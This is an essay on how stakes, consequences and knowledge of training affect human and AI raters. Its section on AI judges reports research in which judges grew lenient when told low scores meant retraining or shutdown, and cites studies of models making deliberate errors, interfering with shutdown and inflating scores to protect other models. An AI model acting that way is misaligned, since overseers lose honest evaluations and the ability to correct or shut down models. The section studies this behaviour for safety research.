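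In a more recent experiment, people did respond to the size of an imaginary prize. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) offered students in Kenya a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of paying the same sum, a 10 percent chance of paying five times as much and a 1 percent chance of paying nothing. With real money, 15 percent of students took the sure sum when it was worth about 80 cents, and 56 percent took it when it was worth about $80, which was close to a typical month's income for them. With imaginary money, the share rose from 28 to 48 percent, and students spent longer thinking about the larger prize.

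They still underestimated their own caution. Among other students, who chose between two gambles with no sure option, 32 percent took the safer gamble when the large sums were real, against 17 percent when they were imaginary. Large stakes did not make people more consistent either. Under the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who takes the safer option in one of these problems should take it in the other. The share taking it differed between the two problems by about 10 percentage points at low real stakes and by 24 at high ones.

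Gneezy and colleagues conclude that a researcher who can't afford high real stakes learns more from high imaginary stakes than from low real ones. If the same is true of labeling, asking annotators to imagine a large consequence would work better than paying them a small bonus. An annotator who earns 50 cents for a good label has a real stake, but it is tiny compared with the kidney damage a patient might suffer. Picturing the patient might bring her closer to the judgment she would make if the patient were real. Holt and Laury's results give reason to doubt this, because their participants treated an imaginary $180 much like a real $2. The Kenyan choice may have been easier to imagine because it was between a certain gain and a chance of ending up with nothing.

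Real stakes also change how generous people are, even when they are small. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give the other, Forsythe and colleagues found that people gave away an average of 48 percent of imaginary money, but only 28 percent of a real $5 and 23 percent of a real $10. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer, people offered an average of 40 percent of imaginary money, 45 percent of $5 and 47 percent of $10, and these differences could be due to chance. Fear of refusal probably explains why the offers were similar, because someone who wants to avoid refusal would offer about as much as someone who wants to look generous.

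The second player does refuse less often when the stakes are higher. Slonim and Roth had people in Slovakia play for sums worth about $2, $10 and $48. When the offer was between 25 and 40 percent of the total, the second player refused it 44 percent of the time at the lowest stakes, 19 percent at the middle stakes and 13 percent at the highest. Players may have found a 30 percent offer just as unfair at every level, but refusing it cost them about 60 cents at the lowest stakes and over $14 at the highest, so fewer were willing to act on that opinion.

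Camerer and Hogarth, whose review includes these games, think money matters here because an unpaid answer can serve another purpose. A person dividing imaginary money can appear generous without giving up any real money. Similarly, people can say they would buy something without having to pay for it. In one experiment, 31 percent said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a box of chocolates, but 9 percent bought it when they had to pay.

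Political surveys give people another reason to misreport their beliefs. Democrats and Republicans in the United States often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered respondents small payments for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. It shrank further when respondents could also earn money by admitting that they did not know. Evidently, some respondents had been giving answers they did not believe in order to support their party, while others did not know the answer and guessed in their party's favor when they had nothing to lose by guessing.

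An annotator may have similar motives. If she compares two answers about a politician she dislikes, choosing the harsher one has no consequences for her and may be satisfying. If a question asks whether a joke is offensive, she may give the answer she wants the company to see. More effort would not correct either label, because carelessness did not cause the error.

### How well this explains the results

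These experiments suggest that money generally improves answers people could have got right by trying harder, but does little when they lack the necessary knowledge. It also tends to change the typical answer when people would otherwise answer to look good, support their side or amuse themselves. Boredom can matter as much as the wish to look good. Siegel and colleagues had people repeatedly predict which of two lights would come on. The best strategy is to name the more frequent light every time, but people find this dull and vary their guesses. They named the more frequent light 70 percent of the time when unpaid and 93 percent at the highest stakes. Labelers who make hundreds of similar judgments a day could easily start varying their answers for the same reason.

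The rule fits choices about risk less well. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people gamble more freely with imaginary money because they want to seem bold. That alone would make imagined choices too bold whatever the size of the prize, but Holt and Laury found almost no difference for small prizes, and the Kenyan students were more cautious with small imaginary sums than with small real ones. Holt and Laury offer the simpler explanation that people do not know how they would behave with hundreds of dollars at risk. People may answer an imaginary question sincerely and with some care but still mispredict what they would do.

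Patience poses the opposite problem for the rule. Waiting for a larger reward looks sensible and mature, so people might be expected to exaggerate their patience when the rewards are hypothetical, but Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no sign that they did. Predicting which averages will differ between paid and unpaid answers is much harder than naming a purpose the unpaid answers served once a difference is known.

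The spread of answers might help show whether people who aren't paid are being careless or giving the answer that looks best. Careless answers should be more scattered than paid ones. Answers chosen to look good should bunch together, because people usually agree on what looks best. In *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) ran the dictator game online with 1,195 people and expected more scatter without pay. They found less, because people dividing imaginary money clustered around the equal split. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 308 people and a larger sum.

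Developers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of quality, and this result shows how that could mislead them. If nearly everyone marks a reply as harmful, they may all have read it carefully and reached the same view, or they may all have seen which answer was respectable. The clustering in the dictator game does not prove that anyone was insincere, since many people do believe in equal shares, but those people could also have split real money equally.

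Researchers often save money by carrying out only some of the choices people make. In a dictator game run by Sefton, people gave away $2.15 on average when the money was imaginary and $1.23 when it was real. When the choice had a one-in-four chance of counting, they gave $2.06, almost as much as when the money was imaginary. In Nigeria, by contrast, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment were slightly more patient over the long delay than people who were certain of payment, while those with no chance of payment did not differ reliably from either group. Experiments that carry out only some choices may therefore understate or otherwise distort the effect of full stakes.

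### Paying for a right answer that may not exist

These experiments paid people in two different ways. Enke and colleagues paid students for correct answers. Holt and Laury paid people whatever their chosen lottery produced, and there was no correct choice. Paying for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer or find it out later, while carrying out a choice requires only that it can affect the person who made it.

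Most labels don't fit neatly into either arrangement. A developer could pay the annotator for noticing that the friendly reply leaves out ibuprofen's effect on blood pressure, because a pharmacist can confirm it. But a pharmacist can't confirm that the cautious reply is "much better" rather than "slightly better", or settle how much risk makes a reply harmful. Carrying out the annotator's choice wouldn't easily benefit her either, because someone else has the headache.

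A developer who wants to reward good value judgments therefore has to choose a stand-in for the right answer, such as the verdict of the company's researchers, an expert's opinion or the majority view of other annotators. With any of these, the developer rewards annotators for predicting somebody else's judgment. That defeats the purpose when the developer wants to know what the annotators themselves think, though it is harmless when the developer wants to learn the other person's judgment.

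### Paying people who label data

Even where the right answer is known, paying more does not reliably improve labels. Jenkins and colleagues, whose work Camerer and Hogarth discuss, pooled 47 studies of financial incentives, mostly for clerical work such as coding items or assembling parts. Forty-one measured how much people produced, and most of those found that higher pay increased output. Only six measured the quality of the work, and the effects there were weak.

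In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts found a similar result on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers who were paid more per task completed more tasks but did not do them better. The higher rate also raised what workers thought the work was worth, so the better-paid workers felt no more generously treated than the others. The payment method made more difference than the amount. A quota, which pays only for completing a set number of items, produced better work for less money than paying for each item.

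Incentives do improve some clerical work. When Riedel and colleagues offered bonuses to people copying handwritten questionnaires onto machine-readable forms, the copyists worked faster and made fewer errors. Larger bonuses worked no better than small ones. Anyone who pays attention can succeed at copying, so one would expect a modest incentive to be enough.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared financial rewards with social ones, such as appeals to a sense of purpose, for Mechanical Turk workers answering questions about a website's content. Most of the schemes had little effect on accuracy. The ones that helped asked workers to think about how other workers would answer and tied their pay to those answers. This makes sense for describing a website, because a worker who looks carefully at a page that plainly has a search box can expect other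 careful workers to report it, so answering correctly is the easiest way to match them.

Better tools may improve judgment more than either kind of payment. Ashton asked people to sort company bonds into four ratings using financial figures. They got 4.6 right on average with no reward, and 5.6 with a prize of about $120 for the top two performers. People who also had a score to guide them got 6.4 right with no reward. Adding the prize lowered that to 6.0, perhaps because they trusted the score less when they badly wanted to win. A bonus could likewise lead annotators to second-guess detailed guidelines that would have helped them.

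Paying for agreement carries a greater risk when the label records a value judgment. Suppose the annotator has read both replies about ibuprofen, has looked up the drugs and thinks the cautious reply is clearly better. If her pay depends on matching four other annotators, she has to allow for the fact that they may be in a hurry and will probably prefer the short, friendly one. The more she knows that the others don't, the more pay she risks by labeling honestly. The InstructGPT researchers created a mild form of this incentive when they chose labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments. Paying for agreement would make the labels more consistent, so a developer who measured quality by consistency would conclude that the payments had improved the labels.

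## The view that raters become lenient when a rating can hurt someone

A bonus for a good label affects only the rater's own pay, but many judgments also affect other people. A manager may know that an employee's work was mediocre and still call it good, because the appraisal determines whether the employee gets a raise. Some organizational psychologists and economists therefore expect consequences to make ratings less informative. They think raters are most frank when nothing depends on the rating and become lenient when it could hurt someone.

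If annotators become lenient when a rating can hurt someone, labels without consequences have an advantage, because an annotator who thinks a reply is poor can say so without harming anyone.

### Appraisals that decide pay and promotion

In 1951 Taylor and Wherry predicted that managers would rate people more favorably when the ratings decided pay or promotion than when they served only research or training. By the 1990s, about half the studies that tested this prediction had supported it. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775. In each experiment, some raters believed their ratings would help decide something like a raise, while others believed the ratings were for research or staff development.

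Ratings that counted were 0.32 standard deviations higher than research ratings, enough to move an employee from the middle of the research ratings to above about 63 percent of them. The simple average of the 22 results was 0.25, but Jawahar and Williams adjusted it upwards because noise in ratings makes a real difference look smaller. They gave every experiment equal weight because three experiments supplied 92 percent of the sample. Weighting by sample size would have raised the unadjusted average to 0.40, mostly because of one experiment with a sample of 34,504.

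The effect varied widely between experiments, and chance explained only 2 percent of the variation. Jawahar and Williams estimated that the true effect could be anywhere from 0.46 standard deviations stricter to 1.11 more lenient, depending on the setting. Some managers evidently do the opposite of what Taylor and Wherry predicted. For example, they may mark down a rebellious subordinate whose work is good.

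Part of the variation had a pattern:

| Circumstances | Rise in ratings when they count (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Real workplaces | 0.41 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.09 |
| Raters from organizations | 0.50 |
| Student raters | 0.22 |
| Managers rating subordinates | 0.40 |
| Subordinates rating managers | 0.09 |
| Rater observed the person directly | 0.41 |
| Rater read a description of the person | 0.15 |
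| Rater watched the person on video | −0.04 |

Leniency was greatest among managers who knew the people they were rating and would have to go on working with them. Laboratory students who were told that their ratings would decide a raise mostly had to imagine it, and it barely affected their ratings. Some of these groups of experiments are small, however. Only four experiments used written descriptions, and the difference between those and direct observation could be due to chance. An earlier review by Murphy and colleagues, which included only two such experiments, found much more leniency towards people described in writing than towards people the raters had observed.

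Managers may rate generously to avoid an unpleasant conversation, spare someone the loss of a raise or encourage a weak performer. Jawahar and Williams cite earlier researchers who argued that managers have little trouble recognizing poor work but are reluctant to record it. A bonus for effort would not solve that problem, because the manager already knows the work is poor.

Managers also agree less with each other when ratings have consequences. When two supervisors rate the overall performance of the same people, the best estimate of the correlation between their ratings is 0.61 if the ratings are for research and 0.45 if they are for administrative decisions. Inflation need not make ratings less informative, since the scores would still show who was best if every manager added half a point to every score. But managers probably differ in how much they inflate and in whom they want to protect,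 so inflation adds differences between raters that have little to do with the work.

It is harder to establish whether ratings that count also reflect an employee's ability less accurately. One way to find out is to compare them with other measures of the same people. Jawahar and Williams describe a review in which job interviews predicted research ratings better than administrative ones, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.36. A second review, of two mental ability tests, found the reverse, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for administrative ones. Its authors attributed this surprising result to the small administrative sample of 10 studies and 581 people.

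### How five stars became the usual rating

Online marketplaces keep records of millions of ratings, so researchers can track leniency over years. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. At the end of a contract, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on qualities such as skill and communication, and the website shows the worker's average to future employers. The share of contracts that earned a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces for which the researchers could get data.

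The workers may have improved, or the website may have become better at matching them with employers. To check, Filippas and colleagues used the short comments that employers also write about each worker. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the comment. The average rating rose from 3.96 stars at the beginning of 2006 to 4.86 ten years later, but the later comments would have earned only 4.25 stars under the old standards. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the rise came from employers giving more stars for the same experience. Employers who called a worker's output "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

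Comments are public too, and if employers have learned to write them more warmly, the true share is even larger. In an experiment that provided a better check, the website began asking employers, in confidence, whether they would hire the same worker again for a similar project. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", yet fewer than 4 percent of employers in the same period gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4 percent publicly gave the worker four stars or more, and over half of those gave five or nearly five. Hardly any employers criticized a worker in public after praising them in private.

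The website later replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, employers' private scores fell while their public scores for the same contracts rose slightly.

There are two likely reasons for the gap. An employer may fear that an unhappy worker will complain, speak badly of her or stop cooperating. Or she may not want to hurt the worker's chances of finding other jobs. The worker cannot retaliate with a bad rating, because the website reveals both sides' ratings at the same time, but could still retaliate in the other ways. Public ratings alone cannot show which reason matters, because they both identify the employer to the worker and affect the worker's prospects.

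In March 2015, after collecting private scores for ten months, the website announced that it would show each worker's average private score to future employers. It never showed individual scores, and it updated the average only after five new ones had arrived. A worker therefore could not tell which employer had been harsh, unless all five had given the lowest possible score. Employers who had feared only the worker's anger could stay as frank as before, but those who did not want to harm the worker now had a reason to be more lenient, because a low score would bring down the average that other employers saw.

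The private scores began to rise immediately, while the comments hardly changed. Over the whole period after the announcement, scores averaged about 0.13 points higher than we would predict from the comments. When Filippas and colleagues followed the same employers over time, they estimated an initial jump of 0.07 points and a further rise of about 0.01 points a month. This is good evidence that some employers were reluctant to do harm even when nobody could trace their scores.

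But the rise was small for a 10-point scale, so fear of the worker's reaction may well explain more of the original gap. The website also made the change for everyone at once, so the comments were the only comparison. Filippas and colleagues point out that workers may have started telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. That pressure could raise scores even if employers did not especially care about the workers' welfare.

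Filippas and colleagues describe the employer's choice with a simple formula. Suppose a worker does a bad job. Reporting it honestly gives the employer some benefit *b*, such as the satisfaction of telling the truth. A bad rating lowers what the worker earns on the next job by an amount Δ*w*, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss, whether as guilt or as trouble from the worker. She gives a good rating anyway if

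*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*.

Δ*w* depends on how other employers rate. In one of the researchers' examples, half the workers do a good job 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time. Employers pay a worker the chance of a good job, given the last rating, multiplied by what a good job is worth. If everyone rates honestly, this comes to 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, so a bad rating costs the worker 0.36. If almost everyone hides bad experiences, employers learn almost nothing from a good rating, and pay after one drops to about 0.50. A bad rating then costs the worker only about 0.18. In this simple version, with only two possible ratings, inflation partly limits itself because it makes good ratings worth less.

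Once most workers on a five-star scale have five stars, four stars no longer looks good, and an employer with a minor complaint has to either harm the worker or give five. Filippas and colleagues think this is why scores kept climbing. Leniency also loses information, because when 85 percent of contracts get the top score, no statistical correction can recover the differences between them.

### Juries and harsh penalties

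A manager's rating is partly a matter of taste, so it may be unsurprising that kindness affects it. A jury has to decide whether someone committed a crime, which doesn't depend on the penalty. In *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) tested whether the penalty influenced juries anyway, using records from 1772 to 1871 from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. England abolished the death penalty for one offense after another during this period. For each one, Bindler and Hjalmarsson compared the change in convictions with the change for offenses that had always carried the death penalty or never had.

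In *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (American Economic Association, 2018), Bindler and Hjalmarsson found that juries convicted more often once defendants no longer faced death, a lasting increase of 22 percentage points. Convictions also rose by about 5 points when the American Revolution stopped Britain from shipping convicts to America, which had been the sentence in about 75 percent of cases.

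The laws were complicated, so Bindler and Hjalmarsson dated each abolition from the first year nobody received a death sentence for the offense. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) reanalyzed their data using only five offenses, including forgery and animal theft, for which the death penalty ended in 1832. The conviction rate on the original charge rose by about 16.5 percentage points. The conviction rate on any charge rose by only 6.5 points, and that rise could be due to chance. Among people convicted by juries, the share found guilty of a lesser offense fell by about 15 points, although that estimate is also uncertain, and recommendations for mercy fell by about 5 points.

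For these mostly nonviolent crimes, juries seem to have softened their verdicts more than they acquitted people. An annotator who wanted to protect someone could similarly mark a fault as minor. The reanalysis also estimated that errors in dating the reforms would make these effects look roughly a tenth smaller than they were.

The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson described a similar change in France in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (English translation, 2019). In 1831 France began requiring one more vote for a conviction, and the conviction rate fell from 61 to 54 percent. The next year, juries gained the power to find mitigating circumstances, and the rate rose to 59 percent. Poisson had only a few years of national totals and no comparison between offenses like Bindler and Hjalmarsson's, so his figures are weaker evidence.

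Juries could have done this honestly. Wrongly convicting someone is worse if the penalty is death, so a conscientious juror should want to be surer before she convicts. Suppose she thinks that convicting an innocent person is 9 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. To do the least harm on average, she should convict only if she is more than 90 percent sure. If the death penalty makes the first mistake 19 times as bad as the second, she needs to be more than 95 percent sure. A juror who is 92 percent sure would convict without the death penalty and acquit with it, although her opinion of the evidence is the same.

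Other jurors may have been certain that the defendant was guilty but refused to let someone die for stealing a sheep. The recorded verdict would be the same either way. The mix of cases may also have changed, since some victims might have been unwilling to prosecute a thief who could hang. Bindler concludes that the punishment affected verdicts even though juries were not supposed to consider it.

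### AI judges told what their verdicts will do

A developer who uses an AI model as a rater can tell it anything about the consequences of its labels. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges to mark 1,520 replies as safe or unsafe. Each judge assessed every reply under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 judgments. In the baseline, the researchers told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. In the other three, they added a short passage about what would happen to the models being evaluated. In one version, models with consistently low scores would be retrained, and in another they would be permanently shut down. In the third, models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

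Some replies were good, some were polite refusals, some were plainly harmful, and some were deliberately borderline. One borderline reply accurately described which household cleaners react with each other but left out the safety warnings.

Gupta and colleagues highlight a result for the borderline replies. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a judge that writes out its reasoning before it answers, marked 33.1 percent of one set unsafe under the baseline instruction and 23.3 percent when the instructions mentioned deployment to millions of users. The researchers had expected the mention of deployment to make judges stricter, because an unsafe model would reach so many people. But deployment is also a kind of reward for the model under evaluation, so a judge that tended to favor that model would become more lenient here too.

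Most of the changes were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points for the different judges and passages. Their detailed results for HarmBench and WildGuard, two public collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, average out to a drop of only about 1.6 points:

| Judge | Average change in unsafe verdicts, HarmBench (points) | Average change in unsafe verdicts, WildGuard (points) |
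|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −2.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.4 | −1.6 |

The drop is fairly consistent on HarmBench but barely visible on WildGuard, where 16 of the 36 comparisons moved towards leniency and 13 towards strictness.

To show that leniency was systematic, Gupta and colleagues counted the comparisons in which unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same. They report 58 out of 72 and calculate that chance would produce such a result less than once in a thousand times. But an unchanged result is not evidence of leniency. In the detailed results, unsafe verdicts fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Without the unchanged ones, 46 out of 62 would still be too many to attribute to chance if the comparisons were independent. They are not, because each baseline result is used for all three passages, so a judge that happened to be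 strict in the baseline round would look lenient in all three comparisons.

The added passages also differ from the baseline in more than the consequences they describe. They begin with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and present the task as part of a safety program, an audit or a deployment decision, any of which might change how a model answers. A passage of the same length that mentioned an evaluation but no consequences would have helped separate the effect of the consequences from the effect of the other changes. Without that comparison, the similar effect of all three passages could mean that the judges were protecting the models, or only that extra context made them slightly less likely to answer "unsafe".

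Some of the leniency also made verdicts more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly marked 10 percent of the good HarmBench replies as unsafe with the baseline instruction, but 7.3 percent with each of the three passages. On plainly harmful replies, where a lenient verdict is clearly wrong, unsafe verdicts fell by an average of about 1.5 points across the two collections. The judges became stricter on refusals to answer ordinary, harmless questions, which a simple tendency to spare the model would not explain. DeepSeek-V3 marked 55 percent of those refusals unsafe at baseline and about 66 percent when the instructions mentioned shutdown.

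Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1-32B's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production". A judge discussing dangerous chemicals would probably sometimes use such words for other reasons, so finding no matches raises some doubt about whether the search worked properly.

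AI judges' explanations often leave out what influenced their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant details to comparisons between two answers, such as an answer's supposed source or age. Judges including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their verdicts without mentioning these details, especially when comparing creative writing. The absence of a cue from a judge's explanation is therefore little evidence of whether the judge is trying to protect another model.

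Ordinary choices about how to set up an AI judge can affect its leniency far more than a warning about consequences. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. A more detailed prompt lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and a different model changed it by as much as 56.1 points, although the judges' overall accuracy seldom changed much. The study tested judgments of accuracy rather than safety, so its figures are not directly comparable with Gupta and colleagues' results. Still, a developer worried about lenient AI judges should probably look first at the prompt and the choice of model.

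The three judges in Gupta and colleagues' experiment were open models, all more than a year old when it appeared in April 2026. Tests of newer judges have mostly examined whether they favor related models. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should, used GPT-5.4 as its judge. It reports that GPT-5.5, from the same company, scored 52.6 percent with that judge, 51.2 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2 percent with GLM-5. The highest score came from GLM-5, which suggests that GPT-5.4 did not favor its successor.

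For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a related test in which Claude models rated transcripts after learning that Claude had written them. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that document, reports a bias below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a more noticeable preference. The improvement is encouraging, but a judge could be impartial about who wrote a reply and still become lenient when a low score would lead to a shutdown.

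Other experiments give more cause for concern. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 acted to protect another model without being asked, such as by making deliberate errors and interfering with shutdown. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflating scores as one way models protect each other. To find out whether this extends to routine labeling, someone would need to repeat Gupta and colleagues' experiment on current models, with a neutral passage for comparison.

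### When an annotator has someone to spare

Human annotators mostly rate machine-written text, so they resemble film reviewers more than employers. Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation in reviews of films and products, because reviewers feel hardly any of the harm a bad score causes. Ratings on film and product websites do tend to be lower and more varied than ratings of people. In the formula, *c* is close to zero for an annotator comparing two replies about ibuprofen, so even a small benefit from honesty should be enough to make the annotator rate honestly. Jawahar and Williams likewise found little leniency in laboratory studies and when raters knew the people they rated only from a description.

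The risk is greater when a label also evaluates somebody's work, as it did for InstructGPT's job candidates. A developer might also ask an experienced annotator to check a colleague's labels. If she knows that the colleague will lose future work because of a low score, she is in much the same position as a manager writing an appraisal. Keeping her name secret would remove the fear of an argument, but it may not prevent leniency, since the employers on the website became kinder even though workers could not trace scores back to them. A better precaution would be to keep the check separate from decisions about pay, or at least not to tell her whose labels she is checking.

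Some people might also be reluctant to hurt a model. A user who is fond of a chatbot may avoid the thumbs-down button if she thinks bad feedback will lead the company to change or withdraw it. The experiments on managers and employers don't show whether many users feel this way, because the participants were protecting other people. Any leniency would mainly distort scores and safe-or-unsafe verdicts. It would affect comparisons less, because a rater who is equally generous to two replies still prefers the same one.

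With an AI judge, the developer can leave the consequences out of the instructions. This is easy enough to be worth doing even if the effect is as small as Gupta and colleagues' detailed results suggest. It may not fully work, because a capable model could guess from the task itself that its verdicts will help to train or approve another model.

In most labeling, though, a lenient verdict could hurt the user, so concern for the user should make a rater stricter. The reasoning is the same as the juror's, except that the lenient mistake is now the worse one. An annotator who thinks that passing a dangerous reply is 9 times as bad as marking a safe one unsafe should mark a reply unsafe whenever she sees more than a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. If she thought the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. Reminding her that patients will act on the friendly reply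 about ibuprofen could therefore lead her to mark it unsafe, even if she thought it no more dangerous than before.

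## The view that people who know they are training a system try to teach it

A rating normally records what someone thinks of an answer. But people who know that a system will learn from their ratings can also use them to influence what it does next. Some researchers who study how people deal with algorithms expect people in this position to give the response they want the system to learn from, even if they would otherwise have responded differently.

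Teaching and honest reporting can call for different responses. A parent may praise a child's handwriting because it has improved since last week, even though it is still hard to read. An annotator might think a cautious reply about ibuprofen is only slightly better than a friendly one, but mark it "much better" to make sure the model learns to mention risks.

Some people certainly try to teach a system they know is learning from them. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users were deliberately training it to be racist and antisemitic. Most annotators, however, are not out to make mischief. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) cite Tay and investigate whether ordinary people also change their behavior when they know an AI will learn from it.

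### Refusing money to teach an AI

The experiments used the ultimatum game. In the first, 213 people played 24 rounds online as the second player, who accepts or refuses each offer. In each round, a partner offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. The partner was another person in half the rounds and an AI in the other half.

Before they began, 110 participants were told that their answers would train an AI that they would encounter in a later session. A picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 were told nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI refused more of the offers between $1 and $3, which the researchers classed as unfair. Both groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often. The test results imply a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation in how often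 the two groups accepted unfair offers.

Refusing cost very little. At the end, the researchers drew one of the 24 rounds at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it. A $3 offer was therefore worth 15 cents if its round was drawn, or about 0.6 cents on average. If all six amounts came up equally often, someone who refused every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents in total. The session took six minutes and paid about 85 cents before the bonus. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might not teach the system if they had to give up more money to do it. The Slovakian players, for example, refused less often when refusing cost them more.

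Even a participant who cared only about money had a reason to be strict. The bonus in the later session would be 15 percent, so if the lesson raised the offer that counted by $1, she would earn an extra 15 cents, three times what all her refusals had cost.

To remove that reason, the researchers repeated the experiment with about 335 people and added a group who were told that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. This group refused more unfair offers than people who knew nothing about training, by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. For people who expected to meet the AI themselves, the difference was about 0.6. Chance easily explains the gap between the two training groups, but with just over 100 people in each, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

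Both training groups also accepted fewer of the fair offers this time, apparently because they were more willing to refuse $4. They had not been more willing to do so in the earlier experiment, so the amount people treated as too low shifted somewhat between two nearly identical experiments.

People who trained an AI for others might still have hoped to benefit, if they assumed that someone else was training an AI for them in return. An article by TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes another version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI. They still refused unfair offers more often. That makes an exchange of favors an unlikely explanation, but it also fits the teaching view slightly less well, because there is little point in teaching fairness to an AI that nobody will play against. Participants may have imagined that someone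 would use it elsewhere, or the mention of training may have affected them in another way, such as making them think harder about what counts as a fair offer.

### When there is nothing left to teach

If people refuse low offers in order to teach, they should stop once the teaching is over. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this by inviting participants back to play and telling them that their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI the first time kept playing the same way.

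The sessions were two or three days apart, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a reprint of a newspaper report. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit, which would be surprising after one session of about five minutes. Participants may instead have decided in that session which offers they would accept, and seen no reason to change their minds by the next one. Either way, the behavior persisted, so it was more than a momentary reaction to the reminders on the screen. This does not show that people were teaching, since they continued when they had no system to teach.

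If the same thing happens with labels, it could affect evaluations as well as training data. Developers often have the same people label training data and then evaluate the finished model. An annotator who became stricter because she was training a model might stay strict during the evaluation, and the developer would then have no ordinary judgments to compare with her training labels.

The researchers didn't ask participants why they had refused. Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, said in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the 2024 experiments, that participants may have felt no particular duty to make AI more ethical. He said the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

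The team's next study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), tried to separate calculation from gut reaction. The AI was learning to play the second player's part, and some participants expected to make offers to it themselves in a later session. These participants would earn the most in that session if the AI accepted any offer, because they could then offer it $1 and keep $9. They could train it to do this by accepting low offers, which also earned them more money immediately.

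Participants in three experiments still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The rejections are hard to explain as an attempt to earn money. But someone could also decide after deliberation that an AI ought to stand up to unfair treatment, even if she would gain from one that didn't. She would refuse the same offers as someone acting on intuition.

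If annotators have thought about what they want a model to learn, a developer can change their labels by explaining how the model will use them. That explanation may make little difference if the word "training" merely triggers a stricter gut reaction.

### Choices that train an algorithm for other people

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. In their experiment, people who knew that an algorithm would learn from their choices were no more generous when the algorithm would also affect others.

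The researchers recruited students in Frankfurt and put them in pairs. Each student first earned 1,200 points, worth €12, by searching for sequences in blocks of zeros and ones. One member of each pair then became the dictator and chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with the other. An algorithm used those 30 choices to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st case, and made that choice on the dictator's behalf. The researchers paid both students for one of the 30 choices, drawn at random, and for the algorithm's choice. All the students knew this before they started.

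The 161 dictators were in five groups, which differed in whom the algorithm would affect. In one group, it would decide only for the dictator's own pair. In three others, it would also help to decide for a future pair of students. In two of those three, the current pair would later receive an extra payment equal to half of what the algorithm gave the future pair. The dictator normally got half of what the future dictator got, but in one of these two groups there was a 50 percent chance that the dictator would instead get half of what the future *receiver* got. The last group had no future pair, but the dictator and receiver might swap what the algorithm gave them.

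In the most relevant choices, one option gave the dictator more and the other gave the receiver more. The table shows how often dictators chose the option that gave them more.

| Whom the algorithm's choice affected | Possible swap | Dictators | Selfish choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pair only | No | 34 | 66 |
| Current pair and a future pair | No | 34 | 68 |
| Current pair and a future pair, with an extra payment to the current pair | No | 30 | 73 |
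| Current pair and a future pair, with an extra payment to the current pair | Yes | 31 | 48 |
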